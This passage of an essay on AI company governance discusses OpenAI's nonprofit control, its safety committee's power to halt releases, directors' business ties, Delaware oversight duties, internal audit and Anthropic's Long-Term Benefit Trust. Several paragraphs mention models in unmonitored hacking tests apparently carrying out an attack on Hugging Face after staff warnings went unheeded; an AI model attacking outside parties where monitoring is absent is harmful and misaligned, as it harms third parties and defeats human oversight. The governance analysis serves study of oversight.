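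OpenAI's nonprofit largely blocks this route, since a bidder could buy most of the ordinary shares and still not appoint any directors. But the chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Traditional investors had little power over OpenAI, whereas its employees and Microsoft, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", had a large financial interest in its growth and supplied things it could not do without. Employees usually dislike risky strategies because they could lose their jobs, but AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and those with shares gain a lot if a risk pays off. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, based on the prices at which employees sold shares.

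This explains the staff revolt of November 2023 well, but some later events don't fit. In August 2026 executives slowed the development of Astra at what they called significant cost. That year 394 employees signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", although many of them presumably held shares. People evidently don't act only on financial interest, especially after a public failure has made caution look like good business.

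The chapter suggests paying employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. It also warns that whoever measures safety would control people's pay, and that typical three-year share awards would miss dangers that appear later. OpenAI could ask the SSC to measure safety, but this would add to the work of a few part-time directors.

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita drew similar lessons from Altman's dismissal. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarizes two of them: a company serious about a social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.

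However, foundations control many companies in Europe, and *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that these companies are fairly profitable and may protect a mission better than ordinary ones. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers but still think of themselves as the company's owners. At OpenAI, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which may make them feel like owners but leaves them little distance from the managers. The comparison is also loose because few foundation-owned companies have to raise money nearly as fast as OpenAI does.

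### Directors who do too much

Most critics fear that directors will be too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that this can happen but argue that directors whom investors can't remove may also do too much. They found only two companies that had given directors full protection from investors, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, and both ended up in a crisis.

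Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that independent directors could override the company to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors tried to end the licensee's sales in Israel by announcing, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its license. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.

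Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023 and argue that the crisis may have left the company less safe because safety-minded researchers later went to competitors. But OpenAI created its Preparedness Framework and safety committee after the crisis, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. Fried and Reiter attribute the dismissal partly to safety, whereas Toner and WilmerHale said safety concerns were not the cause.

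Two cases can't show how often such arrangements fail, and OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no duty to protect investors from losses. Still, the warning matters to people who care only about safety, because directors increase the danger if they intervene so clumsily that the best researchers leave for a less careful company.

### A power short of dismissal

Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, because the nonprofit still controls the company and investors still can't remove its directors. But the SSC's power to halt a release makes a crisis less likely, because a short delay threatens employees much less than a dismissal does. Not For Private Gain called the nonprofit's approval rights over safety the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan.

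A limited power is also easier to practice. The committee has formally requested two delays, so directors and executives both have some experience with such requests. A board that has never intervened has to establish its authority while also winning the argument about a dangerous model.

Ben & Jerry's is the best counterexample. Its directors also used a narrow power, making a decision about a single license without dismissing anyone, but the owner found a way around it. OpenAI's nonprofit is better protected because it appoints the PBC's directors and must approve any sale of material assets. But the case suggests that a narrow power is safe to use only when the other side accepts the result.

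### The duty of oversight

Delaware law gives directors a reason to find out about serious risks. They breach their Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case about the directors of a health care company, if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. These lawsuits usually fail because a plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

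*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, shows when lawsuits over board oversight can succeed. A listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. A stockholder alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no rule requiring managers to report on it and no regular time for discussing it. Managers had received warnings about conditions at the factories, but the board's minutes contained no evidence that directors had heard about them. The court let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It wasn't enough that managers followed food regulations and talked to the board about operations in general.

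Safety is at least as important to a company that says its models could cause catastrophes as it was to Blue Bell. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board, like Blue Bell's, had no safety committee and no regular safety reports. Since September 2024, OpenAI has had a safety committee, regular briefings and meetings with the safety teams, so its directors could probably show that they had made a good-faith effort to oversee safety.

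But the law requires only that directors make an effort at oversight, not that their system be effective. No public evidence shows that the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack reached the SSC. If the warnings didn't, the directors can say they did not ignore them. That defense would be much harder to use again, because the directors now know that executives left dangerous tests unmonitored and that staff had objected. To meet the duty after such an incident, directors should at least ask which tests still lack monitoring, require prompt reports of serious alerts, and record their decisions.

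Courts apply the duty mainly to breaches of the law and are reluctant to punish directors for accepting a business risk. That limit matters less now that California's SB 53 has made it illegal for a developer to violate its own published safety framework. But as *Amoral Drift* explains, under the business judgment rule courts also don't second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without conflicts of interest. A committee that read the mixed evidence on Astra and approved its release would almost certainly not be held liable.

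PBC stockholders can sue the company's directors for breaching their duty, but only on the company's behalf, and any damages would go to the company. The nonprofit has no stockholders who could sue its directors. The duty therefore works mostly through the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster, and it depends on stockholders whose main concern may be their investment.

### Schizer on nonprofit practice

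David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers hired, described a stricter standard at the trial in 2026. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said a nonprofit's board should oversee its managers but let them run the organization. He said choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of the board's most important responsibilities, and that it can properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

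Schizer, who had never been an expert witness before, estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case by then, at his usual consulting rate. The fee is a reason for some caution, but his reliance on assumed facts is a bigger problem. He said OpenAI had departed from customary practice in several key areas, but he based this on assumptions about the company that Musk's lawyer gave him. One of them, about GPT-4 Turbo, conflicts with Murati's testimony. Schizer's general description of what boards do is much less controversial.

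Schizer also thought that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 recapitalization without properly evaluating what it received in return. Microsoft's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more. A stake that large makes the nonprofit's lack of known safety oversight staff harder to excuse, even though shares are harder to spend than cash.

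Schizer's standard doesn't cover cases where directors can't accept a chief executive's conduct but also can't make a dismissal last. McCauley had faced that problem. She testified that the nonprofit structure, which she had joined with cautious optimism, depended on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed.

### Six directors with business ties

In early September 2026, six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain:

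- Sam Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
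- David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers.

Paul Christiano's appointment a few days later made it six of 11, still a majority. On the PBC's board it is six of nine. The SSC is much more independent. If its earlier members have all stayed, only one of its five members, D'Angelo, is on the list.

Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A month's delay to a model would barely affect a bank that uses ChatGPT, and an unsafe model could harm the bank by leaking its data. Altman and Ogunlesi have more to gain from rapid growth, because a larger OpenAI would need more energy and data centers. Taylor's position is ambiguous, because Sierra might benefit from better models but also needs them to be reliable. The count therefore probably overstates how many directors would lose money from a delay.

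It also misses less obvious pressures. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments of Vélez and Vince to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Directors who join a board to help a company go public may see a long delay as a failure even if they own no shares. Nobody has shown that any of the six put a business interest ahead of safety.

The SSC's own independence is enough while executives comply with its decisions. If they refused, the committee might need support from the full nonprofit board, where most directors have business ties. It might also need legal advice, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit has its own counsel. If it doesn't, the committee could have to rely on the company's lawyers for advice on overruling the company.

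### Time, staff and internal audit

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said OpenAI should give its Safety and Security Committee full-time staff and expert consultants if it wanted the committee to be "more than a rubber stamp". Staff would be most useful for finding problems that nobody brings to the committee.

Internal audit would be one way to find these problems. Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board, so that the managers it examines can't suppress its findings. These teams mostly deal with finance and legal compliance. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2023 that AI developers set up such teams for the risks of advanced models. These teams would give the board a more accurate picture of those risks and could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

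An auditor at OpenAI could have compared a list of the company's tests with the records of its automated monitors and seen that the monitors weren't running on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The auditor would only have needed to notice that a safeguard was missing, not predict what the models would do. Two employees did notice and told executives, who went ahead anyway. An auditor who answered to the SSC could have taken the problem directly to the committee.

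Schuett acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for these benefits, that audits would slow people down, and that the results would depend heavily on the auditors. A team of accountants would not know whether a biological weapons test was too easy. Researchers with that expertise might avoid offending the company's managers because they hoped to return to ordinary jobs there. The SSC should therefore control the audit team's appointments, pay and budget.

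OpenAI would also have to decide which board the auditors report to. The PBC must have an Audit & Risk committee, but its members would come from a board on which most directors have business ties. The SSC is the better choice for safety, and the 2025 agreement already entitles the nonprofit to the staff it reasonably needs.

An internal team could continue its work after Apollo Research and the other outside assessors leave, but outsiders are less dependent on the company, so OpenAI would benefit from both. Toner has called for outside audits and for a system for reporting AI incidents similar to the one for plane crashes (OODA Loop, *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*). Such a system would let other companies learn from a failure even if the directors never asked about it.

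### Someone outside who can enforce

A board with good information and plenty of staff might still choose to do nothing. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, considered this the central weakness of companies like OpenAI. Protecting directors from investors doesn't make them keep to the mission. A contract can forbid particular transactions, but it can't specify whom to appoint, when to fire a chief executive or how to balance safety and business in an unforeseen situation. Outsiders therefore need both the power to enforce the mission and a strong motive to use it. Tallarita admitted that this problem might have no solution.

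He thought state attorneys general were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have since been more active than he expected, but California sued OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face. A committee can stop a release the same day, and a regulator can punish the company if it ignores its board. Since each makes up for a weakness of the other, Taylor and Summers have good reason to want regulation, as Toner and McCauley do.

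Written records would help both. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require a record of each important SSC decision, made at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. In *Marchand*, omissions from the board's minutes were some of the strongest evidence against the directors. Directors also have to work out their reasons for a decision when they know a regulator may read them.

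Tallarita also wanted AI companies to disclose as much as public companies do about their ownership, executives' pay, deals with insiders and major contracts. Going public would force OpenAI to disclose much of this. It would also add many stockholders who could sue if the directors ignored a safety problem. But those stockholders would want the share price to rise, and most would lose money from a delay long before they benefited from avoiding a disaster.

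### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is also a public benefit corporation, but a group of trustees chooses most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust first elected one of five directors and would later elect three. The Trust was also entitled to advance notice of certain important board decisions.

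In 2026 the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave the Trust's appointees a majority on Anthropic's board of seven, according to Anthropic. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) said it was set to become the most valuable public benefit corporation.

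Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, sets out who will have power after the sale. The Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders receives one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the co-founders get another class of stock, which carries voting rights only on limited matters.

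| Subject | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors of the nonprofit | Trustees who don't sit on the company's board |
| Main power | Approve or halt actions on safety and security | Elect and remove most of the company's directors |
| Duty of the company's directors on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission against stockholders' and other interests |
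| Who can weaken it | The nonprofit's full board, after notifying California | The founders and employees together |
| Who can enforce its duties | The attorneys general | The company and some long-term stockholders |

Anthropic's trustees are more independent than OpenAI's nonprofit board, since they have no financial stake and don't run the company's customers or suppliers. But their main power, electing directors, is less direct. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the Trust would have to persuade the directors it had elected or replace them, and replacing them would take time. This power is better suited to correcting a slow decline in the company's priorities than to handling an emergency over a single release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the Trust a body for general good governance, not for AI safety.

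The Trust is also subject to weaker enforcement. *Amoral Drift* cites Anthropic's legal advisers as saying that the company and certain long-term stockholders can sue the trustees. They might well sue if the Trust cost them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees for allowing the release of a profitable but unsafe model. The attorneys general at least have no financial reason to ignore such a release.

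Before the filing, Fried and Reiter had praised Anthropic for including what they called a "kill switch", which let a large majority of stockholders end the Trust and remove the directors it had chosen. They predicted that other companies would copy it, and expected it to discourage the trustees from doing too much. It probably would, but it would also discourage them from taking justified action that investors disliked.

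Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic's founders and employees can now together overrule the Trust. This may be safer than leaving the decision to investors, because many of the founders and staff joined partly out of concern about AI's dangers. But at OpenAI, employees with valuable shares forced the board to take Altman back, and Anthropic has given its own employees a formal role in overruling its trustees.
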